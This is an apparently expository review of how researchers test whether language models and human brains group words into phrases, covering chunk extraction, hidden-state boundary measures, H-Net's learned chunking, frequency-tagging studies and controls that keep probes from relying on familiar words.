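| Method | Procedure | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete sequence chunking | Sort each neuron's activity into a few levels, write each state as a string of digits, and repeatedly merge strings that often follow each other | No |
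| Population averaging | Average the states wherever a known item occurs, and keep the neurons that vary little | Yes |
| Unsupervised chunk discovery | Learn a dictionary of vectors such that every state points in nearly the same direction as one of them | No |

Discrete sequence chunking suits only small networks. The researchers applied it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a single hidden state forward. One network had 12 neurons and learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among repeated Es. Converted to digits, its state was 221103343111 at A and 213211131132 at B, and a look-up table of such strings identified every letter in new sequences correctly. This accuracy is less impressive because the network receives each letter as input.

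Wu and colleagues came closer to testing for hierarchy. They built words by joining pairs of existing ones over several rounds, so that AB and CD might become ABCD, and trained networks on sequences of these words. They found more activity patterns, and longer ones, when the words were built over more rounds. They conclude that the networks had internalised the nested structure.

The extraction method makes this hard to judge, because it always builds long patterns by merging shorter ones. If a network memorised ABCD as a flat string, the method could still merge A with B, C with D, and then the two pairs. More rounds also gave the networks more and longer words to learn. A useful control would be a vocabulary with the same number of words and the same word lengths, but in which no words share parts.

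The researchers also replaced a network's hidden state with the one for A, B or C and supplied the next letter as input. The network then predicted C, D or E, as expected. In a harder test, a network that had learned the words ABCD and JKLMN had to learn ABCDLMN. Whenever it reached D, the researchers inserted the state from which it would normally predict L. It then predicted the new sequence more accurately than an unaltered copy did. This shows that the hidden state controls the prediction, but not that the network would combine the two words by itself, because the inserted state supplied the right answer.

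In Llama 3 8B, population averaging produced patterns for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" that identified these words in a new passage with few false alarms. Both the training and test passages were about cheesecake. The method also worked on common English words in several other models, but less well on prepositions, possibly because a model represents a preposition differently in each context.

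Detecting "cheese" requires no grouping, because its starting vector already encodes which word it is. "Cheesecake" is more relevant when the tokenizer splits it, but even then the pattern is at most evidence that the model has stored the word as a unit.

Wu and colleagues used unsupervised learning to find 2,000 vectors for each layer of Llama from its states on Jane Austen's *Emma*. Many of the vectors tracked parts of speech, and some responded almost only to one, such as possessive nouns. Parts of speech are classes of single words, so a vector that tracks one can respond at every phrase boundary without marking the boundary itself.

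Inserting the "cheese" pattern into Llama steered its text towards cheese, and setting the same neurons to zero could make the model avoid the word even when the prompt encouraged it. The patterns therefore affect the topic of the output, but evidence of grouping would require a pattern that recurs at the end of phrases made of different words and has a grammatical effect. For example, inserting the pattern for the end of a subject should make a verb more likely.

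### Changes in hidden states at sentence ends

A boundary might also appear in the size or direction of the change in a model's state from one word to the next. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured these changes in Qwen3-4B, a left-to-right model. They gave it each English story in the Natural Stories corpus as one continuous text and averaged the token states within each word.

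| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | How unexpected the word is | Peaks at the first word of the next sentence |
| Cosine update | How much the state differs from the previous word's | Peaks at the first word of the next sentence |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | How many dimensions the 100 most similar word states occupy | Peaks at the last word |
| Trajectory curvature | How sharply the path of states turns at the word | Lowest at the last word |
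| Layer curvature | How sharply the word's state turns from layer to layer | Drops at the last word |
| Length-to-chord ratio | How indirect the state's path through the layers is | Drops at the last word |

With h_t for the state at word *t*, the cosine update is 1 − cos(h_t, h_{t−1}). Trajectory curvature compares the step into a word with the step out of it:

1 − cos(h_t − h_{t−1}, h_{t+1} − h_t).

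It is 0 if the path continues straight ahead, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses.

He and colleagues tried to predict each measure from the word's position in the story, its unresolved and newly resolved dependencies, and its similarity in meaning to the four preceding words. Adding whether the word ended a sentence improved the predictions considerably for the last four measures in the table, but only slightly for surprisal and cosine update. They conclude that the end of a sentence reorganises the model's internal states in a way that next-word prediction doesn't fully capture.

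Punctuation is a simpler possible explanation. The researchers kept it in the text and averaged the full stop's state into that of the last word. Suppose "old", "map" and the next sentence's "The" have the states (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 0). The step into "map" is (2, 2) and the step out is (2, −2), so the path turns at a right angle and the curvature is 1. If the full stop has the state (2, −2), averaging it with "map" gives (2, 0). Both steps are then (2, 0), so averaging alone has straightened the path and reduced the curvature to 0.

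The layer measures have the same problem. As with "of the best", the model's states at the token "map" can't depend on whether a full stop follows. If the full stop were left out of the average, these measures could single out sentence-final words only if the model predicted the end of the sentence, or if some kinds of word end sentences more often than others. The analysis doesn't control for punctuation or word class.

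The results for Qwen concern only the ends of sentences, so they provide no evidence about phrases. Another part of the study could be used for a better test. Fifty people listened to extracts of natural speech and marked boundaries on transcripts without sentence punctuation. Each additional standard deviation of unresolved dependencies lowered the odds of a boundary by about 31%, even after allowing for grammar and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). A researcher could run a model on these transcripts and measure its states at the word after each marked boundary. This would remove the full stops and include breaks within sentences.

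### A model that learns where to cut

Some models have a built-in mechanism for creating explicit chunk boundaries. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, reads text as bytes (one per letter in English) and learns where to divide it. A small network processes every byte, and a router selects where each new chunk begins. Only the vectors at those positions go to the large main network, and another small network then spreads the main network's results back over the bytes.

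The router's boundary score is

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(W_q x_t, W_k x_{t−1})),

where x_t is the vector at position *t*, and W_q and W_k are matrices that the model learns. H-Net starts a new unit when the score is at least 0.5. If the cosine is 0.6, the score is 0.2 and the unit continues. If the cosine is −0.4, the score is 0.7 and a new unit begins. This is half the cosine update, except that training determines which kinds of change count.

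An additional term in the training loss pushes the share of positions marked as boundaries towards a target. Without it, the model might mark nearly every position or almost none. The researchers therefore choose roughly how long the units are, and the model learns where to place the boundaries. A two-stage version applies the procedure again to the units from the first stage.

The one-stage H-Net places most of its boundaries at spaces. In the two-stage version, the first stage also marks the opening letters of words, which make the remaining letters easy to predict. The second stage mostly forms words but sometimes joins several, as in "the backbone" and "such as". Its units are only slightly longer than words, averaging 7 bytes compared with 6 when the text is simply cut at spaces.

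Hwang and colleagues compared models trained on the same text with about the same amount of computation. Lower bits per byte mean better predictions. The last column shows the average score on seven standard language tests.

| Model | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a standard tokenizer | 0.756 | 53.3% |
| Fixed units of six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% |
| Units cut at spaces | 0.755 | 53.4% |
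| H-Net, one stage | 0.755 | 53.6% |
| H-Net, two stages | 0.743 | 55.5% |

Boundary placement matters, since fixed units do worst. With one stage, learned boundaries work about as well as spaces, which suggests that words are useful units for prediction. The two-stage model does better still. Its larger number of parameters is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the model that cuts at spaces has almost as many. But the second stage also adds another level of processing, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the occasional multi-word units.

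None of this shows that ordinary transformers form such units. H-Net has to divide the text because its main network receives only the vectors at the boundaries, much as a person has to recode words before forgetting them. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for every token at every layer, so its design doesn't force it to group anything.

Its two stages are also not enough to show nested phrases. "The backbone" contains no smaller multi-word phrase. Representing [second [blue ball]] would require one stage to join "blue" and "ball" and a later one to add "second".

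### Signals that only look like boundaries

These methods fail mainly by treating the effects of punctuation, predictability or function words (such as "the" and "of") as evidence of grouping. The table shows where some simple rules would divide the sentence "The table in the middle of the room shook."

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide subject from predicate | [The table in the middle of the room] [shook] |
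| Cut before a function word that follows a content word | [The table] [in the middle] [of the room shook] |
| Cut before words that are hard to predict | [The] [table] [in the middle of the] [room] [shook] |
| Cut at punctuation | [The table in the middle of the room shook] |

The third row assumes that "table", "in", "room" and "shook" are the hard-to-predict words. Each of the last three rules finds some real boundaries without using any information about phrases. The function-word rule correctly starts phrases at "in" and "of". The predictability rule finds the main break before "shook", but it also separates "the" from "room". So a signal that often coincides with phrase boundaries may be following one of these cues.

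The best check is to remove the cue and see whether the signal survives. When Hwang and colleagues deleted spaces from a text, H-Net still often placed boundaries between words, so it doesn't rely on spaces alone. Punctuation is just as easy to delete. Predictability and function words are harder to remove, but a researcher can hold them roughly constant by comparing sentences such as these:

- The table in the middle of the room shook.
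- Early last night and without warning the room shook.

In both sentences, "the room shook" comes after six other words. Five nested phrases end at "room" in the first sentence, from "the room" up to the whole subject, but only "the room" ends there in the second. If the hidden state consistently changed more at "shook" in sentences like the first, across many pairs in which the verb was equally predictable, neither punctuation nor the neighbouring words could explain the difference.

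## Looking for phrase and sentence rhythms in activations

Frequency tagging makes phrases and sentences end at regular intervals, which they don't do in ordinary text. If every phrase lasts half a second and every sentence lasts a second, any response to phrases will repeat twice a second and any response to sentences once a second, so a researcher can look for activity at those rates.

### Four words a second

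Nai Ding and colleagues introduced this version of the method in a 2016 study of the brain. People listened to Chinese syllables at four a second, or to one-syllable English words at a slightly slower rate. An English stream might contain "dry fur rubs skin" followed immediately by "fat rat sensed fear". Two words formed a phrase and two phrases formed a sentence, so at four words a second, words arrive at 4 Hz (hertz, or times per second), phrases at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. The researchers assembled each stream from separate syllables, with no pauses or melody to mark the phrases, so the sound itself had only the 4 Hz rhythm.

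Meanwhile, the researchers used MEG, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The table gives the rates at which activity peaked, as summarised in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (Frank and Yang, 2018) and *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension* (Lo, Tung and colleagues, 2022).

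| Chinese stream | Peaks |
|---|---|
| Sentences of two two-syllable parts | 1, 2 and 4 Hz |
| Two-syllable verbs and verb phrases only | 2 and 4 Hz |
| Sentences of a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable object | 1 and 4 Hz |
| Shuffled syllables | 4 Hz |
| Sentences, heard by English speakers who knew no Mandarin | 4 Hz |

The peaks matched the rates of the units in the stream, and the peaks at slower rates appeared only in people who knew the language. Ding and colleagues concluded that the brain tracks hierarchical structure.

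### What the peaks can and cannot distinguish

A Fourier transform breaks a signal down into regular waves and gives the strength, or amplitude, of each. For a signal with one value per word that repeats every four words, the calculation is short. If the four values are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then, leaving out a constant factor,

amplitude at 1 Hz = √((a − c)² + (b − d)²)

amplitude at 2 Hz = |a − b + c − d|.

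Here are the results for six imaginary units that respond to "new plans gave hope" and to every later sentence of the same form.

| The unit responds to | new | plans | gave | hope | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Verbs, and half as strongly to nouns | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The end of a sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
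| The end of a phrase | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Every word of the subject | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

The first three units respond only to word classes and don't group words, yet together they produce every combination of peaks that the other three do. The verb unit has the same spectrum as the unit that marks the end of a sentence. The noun unit produces the same signal as the unit that marks the end of a phrase, because both phrases in these sentences end in a noun, so no analysis of this stream could tell those two units apart.

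The verb unit also shows that a 2 Hz peak doesn't require a response to phrases. A signal that repeats once a second can contain waves at 1 Hz and at any whole multiple of 1 Hz, called harmonics. The phrase rate is twice the sentence rate, so a response that occurs only once per sentence can produce peaks at both rates.

### The Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe

An, Song and colleagues, including Ding, adapted the method to language models in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025). Their procedure has five steps.

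1. Join four-word English sentences, or four-syllable Chinese ones, into one continuous text and run it through the model.
2. Record the activity of every neuron at every word or syllable. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside the small network in each layer. If the tokenizer has split a word, average over its tokens.
3. Treat the recordings as if they came in at four a second and apply a Fourier transform. A model has no clock, so this rate is only a convention that puts sentences at 1 Hz and phrases at 2 Hz. A signal with four values a second can't show anything faster than 2 Hz, so the word rate drops out.
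4. Shuffle the neuron's activations 1,000 times and compute the amplitudes each time. Keep the neuron if its real value at 1 or 2 Hz lies outside the middle 95% of the shuffled ones.
5. Run a control text in which the words of each sentence are in random order. Keep the neuron only if its amplitude is much higher in the real text than in the control.

The last step was necessary because the neurons that passed the shuffling test were spread almost evenly over all the layers. An and colleagues converted the amplitudes to *z*-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value is from the average, and subtracted the control score from the real one. A neuron counts as a sentence neuron if this difference at 1 Hz is at least two standard deviations above the mean difference for all neurons. Phrase neurons must meet the same condition at 2 Hz. Suppose a neuron scores 3.1 on the real text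 and 0.4 on the control, a difference of 2.7. If the differences have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 2.1 and the neuron passes.

This cut-off is relative, so if the differences follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of neurons lie above it in any model, even an untrained one. Finding some sentence neurons is therefore not informative in itself.

The published definition of the shuffling test takes the "real part" of the amplitude. A Fourier transform gives a real and an imaginary part for each frequency, and the amplitude combines them. If An and colleagues used only the real part, and the text begins with the first word of a sentence, the value at 1 Hz is *a* − *c*. That is −1 for the verb unit but 0 for the unit that marks the end of a sentence, so the test would find the verb unit and miss the sentence-end unit. Anyone who reuses the test can avoid this by using the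 full amplitude.

### Rhythmic neurons in six models

An and colleagues tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier. They found that every model had sentence neurons, phrase neurons and neurons that were both. The table shows where these neurons were most common in the Chinese test, and how closely the numbers of sentence and phrase neurons correlated across layers.

| Model | Layers with the most | Correlation |
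|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (a version trained on Chinese) | Middle | 0.754 |
| Gemma | Early | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 | Early | 0.994 |
| Llama 2 | Late | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 | Late | 0.886 |
| GLM-4 | Late | 0.993 |

The largest share of such neurons in any layer fell from 27% in Gemma to 22% in Gemma 2, and from 11% in Llama 2 to 4.5% in Llama 3.1. The researchers suggest that the newer models may have lost some specialised syntactic processing in favour of other abilities. Because the cut-off is relative, a lower maximum could also mean the most rhythmic neurons are spread more evenly across layers.

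An and colleagues report the same shares and correlations in the later NeurIPS version of the paper. They also suggest that the differences between layers may arise because some models identify phrases early, from nearby words, while others do so only after combining more context.

The researchers concluded from the high correlations that the models handle phrases and sentences by similar mechanisms. Harmonics are a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. A signal that repeats once per sentence tends to produce peaks at both the sentence and phrase rates, so a layer with many neurons that respond once per sentence will score high on both.

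Tokenization may also have contributed to the Chinese results. Averaging corrects for syllables that the tokenizer splits, but many tokenizers also store common two-syllable words as a single token. The Chinese sentences typically begin with a two-syllable noun, such as the words for "teacher" or "chef". If that noun is one token and the syllables after it are separate tokens, the token pattern repeats with every sentence. Shuffling the syllables breaks up the noun, so the control text wouldn't have this rhythm.

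An and colleagues also found that in Llama and GLM-4, the proportion of neurons that passed in both Chinese and English increased in the deeper layers. These neurons can't depend on particular words, but they could still depend on word classes, since both sets of sentences have nouns and verbs in regular positions.

Even if neurons did respond to phrases and sentences, this would not show that the model nests phrases within sentences, because a model that marked the two separately would also produce both peaks.

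### The comparison with the brain

An and colleagues also recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 native speakers of Chinese who listened to similar sentences. Sites that responded at the phrase rate became less common from the primary auditory cortex, where sound first arrives, towards the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, while sites that responded at the sentence rate became more common. Across brain regions, the correlation between phrase-rate and sentence-rate responses was −0.169 in the left hemisphere and −0.197 in the right, neither significant. The researchers conclude that the brain processes phrases and sentences independently, while the models handle both in the same layers.

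The contrast is weaker than it appears from these figures. With only 12 regions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The two sides were also selected differently. The recording sites only had to pass the shuffling test, and each site picks up the combined activity of many brain cells.

The researchers also compared the models' rhythms with the brain's. Using six sets of recordings, they computed how much each pair of sets differed in the model and in the brain, then correlated the two lists of differences. All six models matched the left hemisphere better than the right. For the left hemisphere and whole sentences, Gemma 2 scored higher than Gemma (0.644 against 0.582), while Llama 3.1 scored lower than Llama 2 (0.514 against 0.645). Each score averages only the 100 best-matching recording sites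 for each layer, so even unrelated data would score above zero.

The drop for Llama 3.1 depends heavily on the method. When An and colleagues used the models' spectra to predict the brain's spectra, the gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 shrank from 0.131 to 0.009 for sentences, and Llama 3.1 came out slightly ahead for phrases. The drop is therefore weak evidence that newer models have become less like the brain.

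### Longer and more natural sentences

An and colleagues tested whether the method works beyond four-word sentences by applying it to dialogue, news and literary text in Chinese and English. Every sentence had exactly eight or nine words (or syllables, in Chinese). Each set produced four peaks, which they matched to linguistic units.

| Nine-syllable sentences | Proposed unit |
|---|---|
| 0.44 Hz | The whole sentence |
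| 0.89 Hz | Half a sentence, between places to breathe |
| 1.33 Hz | Three-character phrases |
| 1.78 Hz | Quick alternation of two- and three-character groups |

The peaks for eight-syllable sentences were at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz. They received a similar interpretation.

All eight peak frequencies are whole multiples of the sentence rate. At four syllables a second, a nine-syllable sentence repeats at 4/9 = 0.44 Hz, and the other three peaks are at two, three and four times that rate. For eight-syllable sentences, the sentence rate is 0.5 Hz. A unit that responded only to the first word of each sentence would produce all four peaks at equal strength, without tracking phrases. An and colleagues mention harmonics, but they describe the 1.78 Hz peak as a harmonic of the 1.33 Hz one, which it can't be, because 1.78 isn't a whole multiple of 1.33.

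The sentences as printed also contain cues to where they begin and end. The English ones start with a capital letter, and nearly all end in a full stop or question mark. If the models received these marks, a unit that detected capitals would activate once per sentence, but it would lose this rhythm in the control, where the capitalised word can be anywhere.

In a further test on eight-word stretches of Wikipedia, the sentence peak remained clear, but the peaks were weaker and the real text differed less from the control. The researchers attribute this to irregular content, such as abbreviations, names and fragments of references. Their explanation fits the results, but the peaks could also come from cues at fixed positions, which irregular content would disrupt too. The method can't analyse text in which sentence length varies freely, because such text has no single sentence rate.

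### The same rhythms in a list of word vectors

Frank and Yang challenged Ding's original interpretation. They asked whether a system that doesn't represent phrases or sentences could produce the same spectra, and built one from static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of about 300 numbers that a small network learns for each word by predicting which words occur nearby in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, so it can't contain information about the phrase the word is in.

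They replaced each word in Ding's streams with its vector, held the vector for 250 milliseconds, and added random noise and a short, variable delay. They then computed the spectrum of each of the 300 or so numbers in the vector and averaged the spectra. For Chinese syllables, they averaged the vectors of all the words that could begin with the syllables heard so far.

The spectra closely resembled the human ones in all five conditions. English sentences gave peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. Chinese verb phrases on their own gave peaks at 2 and 4 Hz. For sentences with a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable object, the 2 Hz peak shrank sharply. The one clear mismatch was that shuffled syllables gave a small 1 Hz peak, which the human data lacked. Frank and Yang chose three of the simulation's parameters, such as the amount of noise, to make the English results look like Ding's, but these settings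 can't create a rhythm at 1 or 2 Hz by themselves.

The peaks arise for the same reason as those of the imaginary verb and noun units. In Ding's English sentences, every second word is a noun and every fourth is a verb, so similar vectors recur at 2 and 1 Hz. Frank and Yang got much the same results when they replaced each vector with only a label for the word's most frequent class.

They argue that any account with phrases also needs word classes, whereas word classes alone are enough to explain the peaks, so the simpler account is preferable until some result requires phrases. They don't claim to have shown that the brain ignores structure.

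The argument is even stronger for language models. The sound in Ding's experiment had no rhythm at 1 or 2 Hz, so the listener's brain had to produce it, whether from words or from phrases. But a language model's starting vectors already reflect word class, so the rhythm is present before the first layer processes them.

### Replies from brain recordings

Several groups have since tried to separate the effects of words and phrases by breaking the correlation between them. Burroughs, Kazanina and Houghton (2021), in *Grammatical category and the neural processing of phrases*, recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 20 people who heard streams of word pairs. The fourth column of the table shows what static word vectors predict at the pair rate. The last column shows the probability that a peak as large as the one in the EEG would occur by chance.

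| Stream | Real phrases | Regular word classes | Predicted peak | Chance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold food loud room | Yes | Yes | Large | Under 0.005 |
| rough give ill tell | No | Yes | Large | 0.063 |
| that word send less | Yes | No | Smaller | 0.042 |
| Random words | No | No | None | 0.36 |

The comparison between the first two streams counts against a purely lexical account. Word vectors predict similar peaks for both, but the brain's response was significantly larger when the pairs formed phrases. The result for mixed phrases such as "that word send less" is weaker evidence than it seems, since the word vectors predict a peak there too. Whether the peaks in the two middle rows are significant also depends on which participants are included. When Burroughs and colleagues kept only the 16 people who had heard all four streams, the adjective-verb peak became significant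 (p = 0.044) and the mixed-phrase peak was not (p = 0.15).

Lo and colleagues used a neater manipulation in Mandarin, reversing the words within each phrase. In English, this would turn "white sheep eat grass" into "sheep white grass eat". Nouns still occur twice a second and verbs once a second, but the sequence is no longer grammatical. Among 31 listeners, normal sentences produced peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz, while reversed ones produced a peak only at 4 Hz. Word vectors, however, predicted all three peaks in both conditions.

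This is the best evidence that the brain's rhythm involves more than word classes, although attention could explain part of the result. The listeners had to judge whether each ten-second stream was plausible. They could have recognised a reversed stream after a second or two and stopped processing its words in any depth. Frank and Yang had already suggested that people may not anticipate words in a meaningless sequence as they do in a sentence.

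Kalenkovich, Shestakova and Kazanina (2021), in *Frequency tagging of syntactic structure or lexical properties; a registered MEG study*, tested whether the brain tracks phrases by changing a single sound in Russian sentences. "Povar Diny pechot bliny" means "Dina's cook is making pancakes" and divides into two groups of two words. "Povar Dine pechot bliny" means "The cook is making pancakes for Dina" and divides into one word and a group of three. If the brain tracks phrases, the peak at the two-word rate should be larger for the first kind of sentence. The researchers found no difference, as predicted from word vectors.

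Lo and colleagues reply that the prediction depends on a particular analysis of the Russian sentences. On another common analysis, the three-word part is itself built up in layers, which would change the expected rhythm. Harmonics could also hide a small difference between the two kinds of sentence. The two-word rate is twice the sentence rate, so a response to whole sentences can produce a peak at the two-word rate for both kinds.

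A 2024 EEG experiment with 20 native Mandarin speakers varied grammar and word-class regularity separately. The response at the phrase rate was stronger for grammatical pairs than for sequences without structure, and it depended on how the two words in a pair were related. The brain also tracked word classes that repeated at regular intervals in sequences with no grammar. The evidence so far suggests that both phrases and repeated word classes contribute to the human peaks, and a peak alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

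### What the shuffled control leaves open

An and colleagues cite Frank and Yang, and added a shuffled-text control because of this problem. It rules out some explanations. For example, a neuron that only counted to four, or that followed a rhythm in the model's encoding of position, would behave the same way in both texts and fail the test.

Shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't rule out word classes as the explanation, because it removes the regular spacing of nouns and verbs along with the syntax. Over 60 sentences of the real text, the imaginary verb unit's responses are always in step, and its amplitude at 1 Hz is 1. In the shuffled text, the verb's position varies from sentence to sentence, so the responses mostly cancel out and the amplitude is typically around 0.13. For the noun unit, the amplitude at 2 Hz drops from 2 to about 0.15. Both units would differ greatly from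 the control, so the procedure would probably count the verb unit as a sentence-and-phrase neuron and the noun unit as a phrase neuron. This is an inference from the design, and An and colleagues didn't test it. But they do write that the control isolates "the syntactic and lexical contribution" to the peaks, which is consistent with the inference.

The analysis lacks the baseline that Frank and Yang used, static word vectors. To add it, the researcher would take the model's starting vectors for the same text, treat each number in them as a neuron and repeat the analysis. To compare each neuron with itself, the researcher could also run each word through the model on its own, record the neuron's response and put these responses in the order of the text. Any rhythm in that sequence comes from single words. Reversed phrases would make a better control text than shuffled ones because reversal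 keeps the word classes in a regular pattern.

| Invented amplitudes at 1 Hz | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shuffled words | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Responses to single words, strung together | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reversed phrases | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The published procedure does not distinguish between these two neurons. The additional rows show that A responds to a class of words, while B responds only when the words are in a grammatical order.

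There is some reason to expect many neurons like A. Besides static vectors, Lo and colleagues ran their simulation with vectors from a Chinese version of BERT. The reversed phrases again produced peaks at 1 and 2 Hz, unlike in the human listeners. They don't specify whether BERT processed the words in context or one at a time. They also averaged over all the numbers in each vector, so they could have missed a minority that responded to grammar. Still, the result shows that vectors from a language model can have both rhythms when there are no phrases to track.

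Even neuron B might be responding to how predictable each word is rather than to how the words are grouped, since reversing the phrases changes both. Ruling this out requires changing the grouping while keeping the words the same, as Jin and colleagues did.

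## Checking that a probe does not rely on familiar words

A trained probe can score well on a structure test just by learning where each word usually falls in a phrase. Suppose, for illustration, that in the training sentences "the" begins a phrase in 95 of its 100 occurrences, "company" ends one in 75 of 100, and "they" is a phrase by itself in all 100. A probe that learned only the most common label for each word would be right 270 times out of 300, or 90%. A linear probe can easily learn this if the hidden states still identify the word, because it only has to link the features that identify "the" to the label "begins a phrase".

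### How much of a word survives

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states of 25 models to identify each word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). The table gives the probes' accuracy for English at five depths, from the start of the network to the last layer.

| Model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
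| BERT-base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-2 small | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

Words are harder to identify from deeper layers, but in the newer text generators a probe can still identify about three quarters of them at the last layer. Even in the middle layers, where most studies find syntax easiest to recover, the probes identify at least two thirds of the words in every model in the table. Rare words account for most of the errors, since common words appear often enough in a probe's training data for it to learn their labels.

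Probe accuracy for English inflection, such as plural or past tense, stays between about 90% and 98% at all five depths. Subtracting the selectivity that Li and Subramani report for inflection from this accuracy gives the probe's accuracy on the random labels of a control task. Halfway through the network, that control accuracy was 49% in Llama 3.1 8B and 42% in BERT-base. Some of those answers were right by chance, but a probe can clearly learn a good deal about particular words from the middle layers.

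### Static word vectors

The easiest control is to train the same probe on vectors that contain no context. These can be the model's own starting vectors or separately trained static vectors, like those Frank and Yang used to imitate brain rhythms. The probe should also receive each word's position, because hidden states can encode position as well. BERT's starting vectors already include position, but many current models add it only inside the attention mechanism.

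Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, ran this control on mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. For each word, their probe predicts which word it depends on, called its head, and the type of link between them. On English, the probe found the right head for 74.2% of words from the middle layers and 45.6% from the starting vectors. It found the right link type for 87.1% and 65.4%, respectively. A word by itself is evidently a good clue to whether it is likely to be a subject or an object, but a weaker clue to which word it attaches to.

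The drop in probe accuracy from hidden states to static vectors measures what context adds, which may be much simpler than grouping, such as the identity of the previous word. A word that follows "the", for example, is unlikely to begin a phrase. If accuracy barely drops, the model may still group words, but the labels are too easy to guess from single words for the test to reveal it.

### Part-of-speech tags

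Static vectors mix a word's part of speech with its meaning. To measure how well part of speech alone predicts chunk labels, the researcher replaces every word with its part-of-speech tag and trains a probe on the tags. For "The children found an old map", the correct labels are B, E, B, B, I, E. A probe that assigns B to determiners and verbs, I to adjectives and E to nouns labels all six words correctly.

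A stricter version also gives the probe the tags of neighbouring words, since hidden states contain information about neighbours. One or two words on either side is enough. A probe with enough capacity could work out much of the tree if it had the tags of the whole sentence, and the probe would then no longer test for shortcuts.

Treebank annotators read the whole sentence before deciding that "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk", so their tags already contain some grammatical analysis. Giving each word its most frequent tag avoids this problem.

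If accuracy is much lower with tags than with hidden states, the original probe used more than word classes. It may still have relied on familiar words, for example by using the fact that "say" often introduces a clause and "eat" doesn't. If accuracy is about the same, word classes are enough to predict the labels in that test set, and the researcher needs harder sentences to find out whether the model does anything more.

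### Separate vocabularies for training and testing

A control task estimates how much a probe could memorise. To find out how much the probe's score depends on memorised words, the researcher can test it on content words that did not appear in training. The researcher divides the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into two lists, with "map" and "maps" on the same list, and uses one list for training and the other for testing. Function words have to appear in both training and testing because a language has so few of them.

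When content words are split into a training list and a test list, few sentences use words from only one list. If each list covers half of the content words in running text, a sentence with six content words has roughly a 1 in 64 chance of using only the training list. It is more practical to keep all the sentences, but train the probe only on words from one list and score it only on words from the other. Some information about the test words will still leak into training, because the state of a training word also reflects the words around it. Generating sentences from templates, with a separate vocabulary for each set, avoids this leak.

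The comparison should be with an ordinary split of the same size, since a smaller training set lowers accuracy anyway. If accuracy still drops, the probe had learned labels for particular words. If accuracy doesn't drop, that rules out this kind of memorising, but the probe could still be relying on word classes, as it could when selectivity is high.

### Sentences with invented words

Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is similar but uses invented words, such as "slithy" and "toves". Maudslay and Cotterell used Carroll's idea to test probes in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021).

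One study used a subset of a database of one-syllable nonwords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. Adding regular English endings by rule gave 1,361 word forms. In the test sentences of a treebank of English web text, the study then randomly replaced words for which it had an invented word of the same detailed class, such as plural noun or comparative adjective. The syntax trees stayed the same.

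Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using 24-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both probes assign distances to pairs of words. Maudslay and Cotterell scored the first, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, by how well its distances ranked the pairs. The second, the perceptron probe, is trained only to produce the right minimum spanning tree, and they scored it by UUAS.

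Both probes did worse on the invented words with all three models. The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 points but still beat every baseline. With BERT, it scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used static word vectors and positions.

The structural probe kept less of its advantage. Its baseline ignored the words and predicted the links most common in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

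The percentages make the change look larger than it was. The baseline scored the same on both sets of sentences, so BERT's score fell by only 0.041. BERT's lead was already small because guessing from position works well. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are far more common than others.

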